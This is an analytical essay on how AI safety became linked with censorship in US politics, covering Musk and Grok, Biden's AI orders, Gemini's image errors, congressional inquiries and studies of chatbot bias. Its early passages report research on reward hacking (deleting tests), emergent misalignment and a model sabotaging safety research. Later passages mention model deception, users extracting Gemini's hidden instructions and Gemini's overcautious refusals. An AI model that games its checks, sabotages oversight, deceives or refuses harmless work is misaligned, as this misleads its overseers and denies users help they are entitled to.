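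These experiments support the weakest-looking step in Musk's argument, though none of them used politically slanted statements. The training data was mostly harmful advice, which implies a malicious adviser, whereas a cautious answer about immigration implies a timid one. When Betley's team changed the training data so that the user asked for the insecure code for a computer security class, the harmful behavior did not spread to other topics. The apparent reason for a bad answer seems to matter more than the answer itself. OpenAI's researchers found that training on a few hundred good examples could undo most of the damage.

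Patel objected instead that reward hacking was a more general problem than politics. Most of the computing power in training now goes into getting models to solve problems, and models learn to cheat on those too, for example by deleting the test that would expose a faulty program. If learned deception is the danger, developers have to worry about it whatever their politics. Anthropic had published evidence for Patel's point in November 2025. After its researchers let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks, the model tried to sabotage safety research in 12% of trials. When they told the model during training that cheating was allowed in that setting, the wider misbehaviour fell by at least 75%, although the cheating continued.

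Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", since nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that a model can still fool people about what it did. A rocket engine, for example, may work perfectly and still contain something its designer never disclosed. Musk then proposed ordinary alignment research, building tools to trace a model's mistakes and deceptions inside its network, and praised Anthropic's work on such tools.

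Most people who work on catastrophic risk would agree that a powerful, deceptive model is dangerous, because it could behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but they doubt that a truthful one is safe. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered real physics and still served their governments. He also asked why a curious machine would keep humans, when people study the universe without spreading chimpanzees across it. Musk replied that people do protect chimpanzees and that humanity is more interesting than rocks, but conceded that "these things are only probabilities". Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that the easiest way for a machine trying to find out where humanity will go is to make the answer "nowhere".

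The remaining part of the argument is a good reason to train models to be honest, and it applies equally to falsehoods that please progressives, conservatives or Musk.

### Grok's record

In February 2025 users found that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. The company's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI (Nolan 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*), and xAI removed the instruction. In May Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on baseball and other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's instructions.

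A month later Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Most published counts of killings supported this. Musk called the answer "objectively false" and said he was working on it. In early July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a separate update that had been active for 16 hours. It said the update had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts and had restored an old instruction not to fear offending the politically correct. In an interview posted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the scholar Sahana Udupa described a tendency to produce hateful extremist content in the guise of "fun" vulgarity.

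These episodes involved written instructions, which a company can quickly delete, so they don't confirm the experiments on training. But they do show that a small political adjustment, in this case against political correctness, can have large unintended effects. Users also noticed that Grok 4, released the same week, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel. A model that relies on his posts to find the truth substitutes his politics for those of a company.

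Musk has written that "rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI". Marcus's *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”* quotes this line alongside an answer from Grok accusing Musk of "a casual disregard for vetting". xAI's own figures are stronger evidence than a chatbot's opinion of its owner, which proves little. The company's risk framework of August 2025 allowed the release of a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases on the MASK benchmark, and xAI reported that Grok 4 lied in 43%.

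The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F in July, down from a D the previous winter, with failing marks for current harms, governance and existential safety. The institute is unlikely to be politically hostile to Musk, who once funded it and signed its letter. Other companies also got low grades. Anthropic had the highest, a C+, and six of the nine companies failed on existential safety. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh.

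Jimmy Ba, the xAI co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). Anonymous former employees told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that, to Musk, "safety means censorship, in a sense" (repeated in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*). An engineer, Devin Kim, later made a similar complaint in court. He says xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could present his concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg, 2026, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*).

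Musk responded to the employees' account by saying that "everyone's job is safety" at xAI and that a separate safety department would be a fake one meant to reassure outsiders. He said that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams and made the safest car and rocket. Mowshowitz pointed out that both companies do have such teams.

### What conservatives took from Musk

Musk warned of extinction, and conservatives could hardly dismiss him as a censor. Carlson's viewers heard the case for regulating AI from the man who had just released the Twitter Files. Wanting the government to stop AI from killing people was also consistent with wanting it to leave speech alone, and Musk's support for SB 1047 suggests that he meant both.

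Conservative outlets were quicker to pick up Musk's complaints about politics than his warnings about extinction. The Daily Wire reported his plans for a laboratory as an effort to fight woke AI, and quoted his line about deadly lies. The line lent itself to a political reading, because a reader could accept that AI might be deadly and blame the companies with the most safety staff. In February 2026 Musk told Anthropic that its AI "hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men", and called this "misanthropic and evil" (Fox Business, *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*). When Mowshowitz posted the complaints about xAI that month, Musk's defenders filled the replies, and some told Mowshowitz that any mention of safety was evil and meant censorship.

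Angry replies on a platform that Musk owns are a poor sample of conservative opinion. Still, Musk probably did more to make other companies' safety work look political than to persuade conservatives of his own warnings. He constantly accused specific companies of bias, while xAI offered no example of good safety work.

### "Dario is right"

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He feared that AI would soon improve itself faster than companies could control it, and cited cyberattacks that OpenAI's models had carried out without permission (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). An hour later Musk quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*,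 wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, though he had signed the 2023 letter.

Musk had financial reasons both to favor an AI slowdown and to oppose one. A slowdown helps a company that is behind, and by November Musk was telling SpaceX staff, who now included xAI's, that they were behind in AI. But SpaceX was also renting computers to its rivals, and would gain little if they cut back. Anthropic's bill alone was due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December, according to Faisal (2026), in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*.

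*Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026), published in The American Conservative, reported the appeal without treating it as a plot. Trump rejected the appeal in terms that applied to Musk as much as anyone else. He called people who wanted a slowdown a "negative force" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*) and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

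Trump's allies were more selective about whom they criticized. On the night of the appeal, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Musk's company, to slow down voluntarily, and said that failing to do so would prove they were after "regulatory capture". Within two weeks, a memo attacking effective altruism was circulating in the White House, the start of a larger campaign that month. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo named Amodei as a builder of the movement, and that Trump's allies were making him the face of "doomerism" although Musk, Altman and Hassabis had asked for the same thing.

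Ideas alone can't explain the difference. In 2022 Musk had recommended William MacAskill's book on longtermism as "a close match for my philosophy", and his safety adviser, Hendrycks, ran a group that had taken millions from FTX. Amodei denied belonging to the effective altruism movement. But Musk had spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024, and had made up with Trump after their 2025 quarrel. Amodei's company had clashed with the administration all year, and he had written 3,800 words where Musk had written three. Curi and Caputo's sources said Amodei's politics made him an easy target, and one senior official called him "a little too weird" for Trump.

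Three weeks after endorsing Amodei's essay, Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit SpaceXSI, after an order from Trump to call the technology "super intelligence" (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*).

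## 2022–2024: whether Biden's AI policy invited the identification

Musk mostly blamed companies for mixing safety with progressive politics. Other conservatives blamed President Biden, whose administration dealt with bioweapons, biased hiring software and fake videos in a single AI policy. Whether he invited people to confuse AI safety with censorship depends partly on what that policy required and who had to comply.

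The Biden administration set out its AI policy in five documents. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a statement of principles. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, published *AI RMF 1.0*, a guide to managing risk. That July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the promises listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). In March 2024 Shalanda Young, the White House budget director, issued rules for agencies in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

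| Document | Equity | Content | Frontier risk | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Equity assessments and tests for discrimination | No limits; free speech is among the rights to protect | None | None |
| NIST framework | Management of harmful bias | No limits on lawful speech | No rules specific to frontier models | Voluntary |
| Company commitments | Tests for bias and research on it | Marks on AI-made sound and images | Tests for weapons, hacking and self-copying; protection against theft | Voluntary |
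| Executive Order 14110 | Section 7 and parts of others | Labels for AI-made content; advice to agencies on "misleading" outputs | Reports to the government on the largest models | Bound agencies; the reporting rule also bound companies |
| Guidance to agencies | Tests for unequal results | Safeguards where AI limits speech; optional contract terms on "misleading" outputs | Optional contract terms | Bound agencies, except in national-security systems |

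### What "safe" meant

The Blueprint's first principle was that people should not face unsafe or ineffective systems. Designers were to test a system before using it and withdraw it if it put people in foreseeable danger. A separate principle covered discrimination, but the officials who presented the Blueprint described equity as the purpose of the whole document. The Columbian's *White House unveils artificial intelligence bill of rights* quoted Alondra Nelson, a deputy director of the science office, as wanting to "put equity at the center". The article also noted that the document set out no enforcement measures.

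NIST used a narrower definition of safety, taken from an international standard, under which a safe system does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". Neither an offensive joke nor a biased ranking of job applicants is unsafe in this sense. NIST discussed that kind of bias under fairness. Congress had ordered NIST's risk management framework in a law passed before Biden took office, and more than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

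The company commitments, which the White House set out in a document of a few pages, dropped this distinction. Under the heading "Safety", companies promised to test whether their models could help with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, whether the models could copy themselves, and whether they posed "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". In one sentence of a later promise about bias, the companies agreed to empower "trust and safety teams" and advance "AI safety research".

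The companies' voluntary commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and PBS noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that they did not settle who would check on the companies. Groups concerned with catastrophe were still pleased. The Center for AI Safety praised the tests for biological, cyber and self-replication risks in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. The Centre for the Governance of AI thought, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the commitments gave national security more prominence than NIST had, since NIST listed it alongside privacy and fairness. Both groups saw their own priorities in the commitments, and a conservative looking for progressive politics could also find them there.

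### The reporting rule

Executive Order 14110 had eight principles. The first was that AI must be safe and secure, and the fourth was that AI policy must advance equity and civil rights. Nearly all of the order instructed federal agencies, and the main exception was a rule on frontier models.

Biden based this rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department if they were building a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could make it much easier for amateurs to produce chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, could enable powerful cyberattacks, or could escape human control through deception. A company could not avoid the rule by adding safeguards.

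Nobody can be sure what an unfinished model will be able to do, so the order relied on the amount of computation used in training until the department worked out a better test. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A laptop performing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to reach 10²⁶.

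Owners also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would take 10⁶ seconds, or a little under 12 days, to perform the 10²⁶ training operations at which a model had to be reported, though real training is slower. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of that threshold, so the rule mainly concerned models that nobody had released yet.

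Companies had to tell the government what they were training, who held the model's weights and how they protected them from theft. They also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until NIST wrote guidance on these tests, the results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication, and the use of software "to influence real or virtual events". The last phrase probably meant a model operating other programs or machines, which the July commitments had described more clearly, though it might sound like election interference. The rule did not require a licence or give officials the power to stop a model.

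The order's definition of red-teaming could have brought equity into the rule. It described red-teaming as a search for flaws that included "harmful or discriminatory outputs", and companies would eventually have to report any tests that NIST's guidance covered. Officials could therefore have asked for results on bias, but they had not done so by July 2024, when NIST published draft guidance on deliberate misuse of these models.

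### Civil rights and synthetic content

Biden's language on civil rights was more combative than his instructions. He wrote that his administration "cannot—and will not—tolerate" AI that disadvantaged people who already lacked equal opportunity. In section 7 of his executive order, he mostly told agencies to apply existing law, and none of his instructions there concerned a chatbot's opinions. The attorney general was to coordinate enforcement against discrimination and report on the use of AI in sentencing, parole and policing. The Labor Department had a year to advise federal contractors on AI in hiring, and the housing department had six months to issue guidance on software that screens tenants or decides who sees housing advertisements. Health and agriculture officials had to address how people could appeal to a human being when software helped decide on public benefits.

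Section 4.5 dealt with synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound and video that a computer has produced or heavily altered. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways to trace the origin of such material, detect it, and mark it with a watermark, a signal that is hard to remove. The report also had to cover ways to prevent AI from producing child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent. Guidance would follow within another 180 days. The budget office would then tell agencies how to label their own material, so that the public could recognise a genuine government video. The section did not require anyone outside the government to label content, or anyone at all to take down false or offensive posts.

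Biden came closer to content moderation in section 10, on the government's own use of AI. He asked the budget office to recommend safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from chatbots and image generators. He also asked officials to develop recommendations on outside testing with CISA, the agency that the Stanford researchers had consulted before the 2020 election.

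Young repeated the list of bad outputs in the 2024 guidance, where she encouraged but did not require agencies to make vendors test for them. Agencies did have to check, by December 1, 2024, any AI that affected people's rights for different results across demographic groups, and correct disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or reduced equity. They had to stop relying on a system for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, though officials could grant waivers.

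Her definition of safety was the broadest of the five. "Safety-impacting" AI included systems that could significantly affect mental health, the climate or the integrity of elections, and harassment counted as a harm. But she also listed uses of AI that agencies should presume to affect people's rights, and the first was "Blocking, removing, hiding, or limiting the reach of protected speech". An agency that wanted to use AI this way had to assess the effects, consult the people affected and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human. The memo therefore treated automated censorship as a danger, though a libertarian might reply that the government should not be limiting protected speech at all.

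NIST's advice on chatbots mixed the subjects more thoroughly, putting false information and weapons of mass destruction on one official list. In July 2024, as Biden's order had requested, NIST published a supplement to its framework that listed twelve risks from generative AI. They included help with chemical and biological weapons, hateful content, harmful bias and threats to "information integrity". The supplement was voluntary, like the framework.

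### The complaint against bundling

Conservatives who had followed the fight over disinformation research had reason to be suspicious by then. CISA was involved again, and the words "misleading" and "inflammatory" applied to much lawful political speech. The order also created an AI Safety and Security Board at the Department of Homeland Security, which had announced its Disinformation Governance Board 18 months earlier. The new board's job was to advise on power grids and other critical infrastructure, but its name was unlikely to reassure people who remembered the earlier board.

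Such a reader would also have doubted that the companies' commitments were voluntary. The administration was drafting an executive order and seeking legislation when it obtained them, and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". Officials had pressured Facebook with the same combination of requests and possible regulation. Federal contracts also gave officials influence, since a company might change its public chatbot rather than build a separate one for the government. Jim Jordan's committee later subpoenaed 16 technology companies over the theory that the administration had pressured them to censor AI, as Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* describes.

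People who wanted AI safety to mean only preventing catastrophe had a different reason to object. In 2023 Mitt Romney was frightened by what he had heard about AI, and Josh Hawley wanted to license it. A short measure on bioweapons and stolen models might have kept such Republicans interested. Biden put the reporting rule in an order that also promised to advance equity and recruit a diverse workforce, so the rule's defenders had to defend the rest of the order or explain why they would not. Landau-Taylor, who has little sympathy for either camp, thought that people worried about misinformation and bias were trying to borrow the intellectual authority of those worried about extinction. If so, the association helped the first group and hurt the second.

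### The defence

Biden's defenders can answer that the order gave each subject its own section, its own responsible officials and often its own legal basis. The Defense Production Act was the basis for the reporting rule, but not for anything in section 7. A company that built a small hiring program had no duty to report it, and the order did not instruct any developer to suppress a lawful opinion. In section 10, Biden was asking what the government should require of the software it bought, as any large customer might. These points are right about the law, but they do not fully answer the worry about jawboning, in which officials apply pressure without a legal instruction.

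There were also good reasons to cover discrimination. Software that illegally rejects job applicants does harm now, and the government has a duty to enforce the law against it. Biden's supporters included civil-rights groups, unions and ethics scholars, and the scholars already complained that Washington worried too much about catastrophes they considered imaginary. An order limited to bioweapons and AI escaping human control would have offended these supporters and might not have won over Republicans who opposed regulation on principle.

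### Dates and comparisons

The bundling of subjects in Biden's executive order cannot have started the identification of AI safety with censorship. Andreessen published his first essay on the subject on June 6, 2023, nearly five months before Biden signed the order and six weeks before the company commitments. Musk had called woke AI deadly in December 2022. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights appeared before either man's attack, but it dealt with software that affects jobs, loans and benefits, while Musk was complaining about ChatGPT. AI companies had already given critics a reason to connect the subjects by using the same training method to prevent dangerous answers and offensive ones.

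Despite these dates, the order may have influenced people who came to the subject later. At an Iowa rally in December 2023, five weeks after the signing, Trump promised to cancel Biden's order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing Ideas on the development of this technology". Bundling was therefore not the party's only objection, but these statements are the best evidence that Biden's wording helped the charge spread from investors to Republican leaders.

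Trump's own policies also combined safety with civil rights, so it is doubtful that conservatives objected to the combination alone. In December 2020 he signed an order on the government's use of AI that called for systems to be safe and secure and to respect civil rights. In 2025 his Office of Management and Budget replaced Young's guidance with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which still included a promise of "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy".

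The vocabulary had changed. Many conservatives understand civil rights as equal treatment under the law and equity as trying to equalise results, which they oppose. Biden might therefore have avoided some of the hostility by referring to "civil rights" instead of "equity" and dropping words such as "inflammatory". However, this comparison doesn't show whether conservatives objected to the words or to the president who used them, and few people outside the government were paying attention to AI policy in 2020.

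California's SB 1047 is a test of the narrower agenda. The 2024 bill dealt with catastrophes and had no rules on speech or equity, but Andreessen's firm and most leading developers still fought it. Opponents mainly argued that it would damage innovation and open models, and some called it an effective-altruist project. Bundling safety with speech and equity does not explain either complaint, and the second is easier to make against a bill that deals only with catastrophe. The bill is weaker evidence about the charge of censorship, because it came after more than a year of argument over woke chatbots and many of its opponents were businesses and California Democrats who would have objected to its costs anyway.

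The last comparison is between the reporting rule and federal testing of frontier models. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code, and the reporting rule ended with it. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order (Federal Register, 2025). The testing continued, though the AI Safety Institute, which ran it, was renamed that June without the word "safety".

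The survival of testing suggests that officials could tell work on dangerous capabilities from work on bias when they wanted to. It gives some support to the safety advocates' complaint, because the testing proved acceptable under a different label. But Trump kept no version of the reporting rule, which was also about dangerous capabilities. The rule was compulsory, while companies submitted their models for testing by agreement. Some Republicans had objected from the start to using a law on military supplies to demand information from software companies. A narrower order might have spared the rule the charge of censorship, but it would still have been a regulation, and the next president could have cancelled it just as easily.

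## 2024–2026: "woke AI" and the House Judiciary investigations

"Woke AI" is a conservative term for systems that seem skewed toward progressive views on race, sex and politics. Until 2024, people who complained about it relied mostly on screenshots of ChatGPT's answers and refusals. They gained pictures as evidence after February 1, 2024, when Google added an image generator to its chatbot, which it soon renamed Gemini. Within three weeks, users were sharing its portraits of black Vikings, a female pope and American founding fathers of several races.

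### The Gemini pictures

Users also found that Gemini would draw a black family but often refused to draw a white one. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) described outrage over the refusals and the historical errors. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on February 22 and did not begin restoring the feature until August.

The day after the shutdown, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president who ran Google's search and advertising businesses, admitted in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive". He gave two causes. First, Google had applied a correction too widely. Image generators learn from existing pictures, so a request for a chief executive tends to produce a white man. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, which makes sense for a picture of someone walking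 a dog, because the request doesn't specify the person's race. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" (quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*), such as a German soldier in 1943. Second, Gemini had become much more cautious than Google intended and had started treating harmless requests as offensive.

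Google did not describe the tuning in detail. Some users got Gemini to output what looked like its hidden instructions, and reported that the chatbot added words for race and sex to their requests before passing them to the image generator.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public (2024). The same report says that many conservatives blamed safety work because Google had pursued diversity as part of tuning the generator to avoid the mistakes of earlier ones, which had produced violent pictures and sexual pictures of real people. Someone who concluded that Google's safety tuning included a view about race was therefore right.

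Gemini's pictures persuaded people whom earlier complaints had not reached. Judging whether ChatGPT is unfair to Republicans takes some knowledge of politics, but anyone can see that a black man in a Nazi uniform is wrong. The errors were also all biased in the same direction, and critics asked how a company with thousands of reviewers had released the product without anyone noticing or daring to object. Marc Andreessen had warned eight months earlier that a narrow elite would put its values into AI, and Gemini was the strongest evidence for his warning.

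But the fault came from work on representation, which belongs to AI ethics. That work is unrelated to keeping models from helping to build weapons or escaping human control, except that developers use similar tuning for all three. Google had done too little testing, and Pichai's remedies included better evaluations and red-teaming, which catastrophic-risk researchers also ask for.

### Grants for moderation software

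Jim Jordan's House subcommittee, which had spent 2023 investigating disinformation researchers, turned to AI two weeks before the Gemini pictures spread. In early February 2024 its staff published an interim report on the National Science Foundation, the agency that pays for much of the country's university research. Townhall (2024) quoted the report's charge that taxpayers were funding "censorship and propaganda tools" for governments and large technology companies. Rep. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the subcommittee, repeated the charge in her office's *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, which described multi-million-dollar grants and accused officials of hiding the foundation's role from the press.

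The subcommittee did publish an embarrassing document, a University of Michigan team's notes for a pitch to the foundation. The team was building software to help platforms find posts that repeated claims already judged false. In the notes, it offered platforms a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". Since the researchers themselves had used the word "censorship", conservatives could reasonably ask why the government was paying for this.

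The foundation answered that it did not censor anyone and had no part in platforms' rules. Its grants paid for research and prototypes, and a platform would still have had to adopt a tool and decide what to remove. The software used AI to sort what people posted, not to control what a chatbot said. The interim report extended the older complaint about social media, and its subject had little in common with the safety of AI models beyond the technology.

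Jordan held a hearing on February 6 and subpoenaed the foundation the same day. The witnesses included Greg Lukianoff, who heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group that has defended people of many political views. FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on ‘chilling threat’ to free speech* (2024) summarised his case against regulating AI. He acknowledged that AI might pose serious dangers, but feared that a panic would let a few people decide, in the name of safety or alignment, which ideas and questions were permissible for everyone else. This argument is more careful than the subcommittee's because it doesn't depend on showing that anyone had already censored a model, and it is also a reason to keep laws on catastrophic risk narrow.

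Democrats and Republicans bickered through the hearing. R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government*, written from a free-market position, noted that members of both parties worried about White House officials pressuring technology companies, though they disagreed about which president's officials to worry about.

### "Censorship's Next Frontier"

The subcommittee made its main charge about chatbots in a December 2024 staff report, "Censorship's Next Frontier". The report argued that the Biden administration had moved from paying for tools that suppress speech to controlling the AI systems that produce it. *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, from Rep. Hageman's office, summarized the charge as the administration "coercing developers to suppress content".

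The argument has three steps:

1. Biden's officials urged companies to reduce "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination" in their models.
2. The companies complied because the same officials could regulate them or buy from them.
3. As a result, the models withheld or distorted lawful opinions.

The first step is true and was always public, since the language appears in the 2023 voluntary commitments and Biden's executive order. The second is plausible, given how the White House had treated Facebook over vaccines. But the staff relied largely on public policies, grants and agreements, which cannot establish the third. Most of the plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri had lost because of a similar gap in their evidence.

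No published evidence shows that an official asked Google to make Gemini's image generator show a range of people. Google did promise the White House in July 2023 to test its models for bias, and it released the image generator seven months later. But Google had adopted a principle against "unfair bias" in its AI in June 2018, when Trump was president. Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, also gave a commercial reason for showing a range of people, which was that Google's users come from all over the world.

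### Letters to 16 companies

Jordan looked for such evidence once Republicans controlled the White House. On March 13, 2025, he wrote to Adobe, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. He gave them two weeks to supply their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* says he wanted to know how far officials had "coerced or colluded with" the companies.

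Engadget called these demands subpoenas, which companies must obey, but the House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*, an index of Jordan's correspondence, lists all 16 as requests for information. Jordan asked for material from January 1, 2020, to January 20, 2025, a period that includes more than a year of Trump's first term and nearly three years before ChatGPT's release.

xAI was the most conspicuous absence. Elon Musk was working for Trump at the time, so leaving out his company looked like a favour. The list itself suggests another reason. The 16 companies are exactly those that had signed Biden's voluntary commitments: seven in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. xAI never signed. Nor did foreign developers such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which Jordan also left out.

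Jordan did issue subpoenas on neighbouring subjects, which are easy to confuse with the AI inquiry:

| Date | Recipients | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 6, 2024 | National Science Foundation | Subpoena | Research grants |
| Late February 2025 | Eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta and X | Subpoenas | Foreign governments' demands to remove speech |
| March 6, 2025 | Alphabet | Subpoena | Censorship under Biden |
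| March 13, 2025 | 16 AI companies | Letters | Biden officials' pressure over AI |
| March 16, 2026 | Ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI | Letters about existing subpoenas | European and other foreign censors |

The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) reported that companies in the foreign inquiry had handed over thousands of documents about their dealings with European officials. After the Alphabet subpoena, Google's lawyers described pressure from Biden's officials in a September 2025 letter, but that pressure was over COVID-19 videos on YouTube.

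The AI letters have produced no comparable result. The index, which runs to late July 2026, lists no subpoena about Biden-era pressure on AI companies, and the committee is not known to have published any message in which an official told an AI company to make a model withhold a lawful opinion. Companies may have sent documents that the committee kept private, but Jordan had a strong incentive to publish any damaging ones, as he did with the disinformation researchers' tickets. In early December 2026, the House Judiciary Committee's Republicans were using their home page to promote reports on sports broadcasting and on ActBlue, a Democratic fundraising platform.

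Jordan has little time left to investigate, because House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) explains that Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas when they take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. The newest plans it lists, from late November, are for investigations of Nvidia, export controls and the Trump administration's part in reinstating Nvidia's chief executive. The allegation that Biden's officials coerced AI companies will probably get no further than it had by December 2024, when Jordan's staff had evidence of what officials wanted but none that they forced a company to suppress an opinion.

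### How far chatbots lean left

Whether chatbots have a political slant is a separate question from whether officials caused it, and conservatives are on firmer ground here.

Early studies tested models for political bias with questionnaires. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave 11 such tests to 24 models and reported in 2024 that nearly all the chatbots scored left of centre. Models trained only to predict text, and not yet tuned for conversation, scored close to the middle. This suggests that tuning adds the slant, but untuned models often answer such questions incoherently, and random answers also average out near the middle. Paul Röttger and colleagues found another weakness in the method the same year. Models answered differently when they could write freely than when they had to choose from a list, and real users seldom give chatbots a list of answers.

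In a study released in May 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions, and collected 180,126 judgments of which way the answers leaned. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Democrats also saw a left lean, though less strongly than Republicans. OpenAI's o3 seemed to lean left on 27 of the 30 questions. A version of Gemini seemed to lean left on only six and right on three. Google, which had the most notorious model of 2024, therefore had one of the most neutral a year later. When the researchers told the models to answer neutrally, people saw less slant.

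This is the best measurement available because the sample is large and respondents agreed across parties. But it measures perceptions, and if most readers hold a mistaken belief, an accurate answer will look slanted to them. A model that attributes global warming to human activity agrees with most Democrats and is also correct, whereas a model that calls for a ban on assault rifles has taken a side on a policy question. Studies that count both as left-leaning will overstate the bias that developers ought to fix.

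AI companies have reported less bias in their own tests. In October 2025 OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics, some worded as a committed liberal or conservative might ask them. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Those responses include answers about recipes and spreadsheets. If one response in a hundred concerns politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

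In November 2025 Anthropic tested AI models with 1,350 pairs of requests for the same help from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a Democratic policy and another for a Republican one. It counted a model as even-handed if the model helped both sides with equal effort and quality. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. However, Anthropic had designed the test, and one of its Claude models did the main grading.

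A 2026 Washington Post analysis was less favorable to both companies. According to a Taiwanese summary, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), the newspaper examined answers on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave a right-leaning view alone. Each issue counts for more than three percentage points, so a different selection might have changed the totals, but it would be hard to explain Claude's complete lack of exclusively right-leaning answers that way.

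The Post's figures would not necessarily contradict Anthropic's even if both had tested the same models. A chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean left when asked what to think, which is what conservatives mostly complain about.

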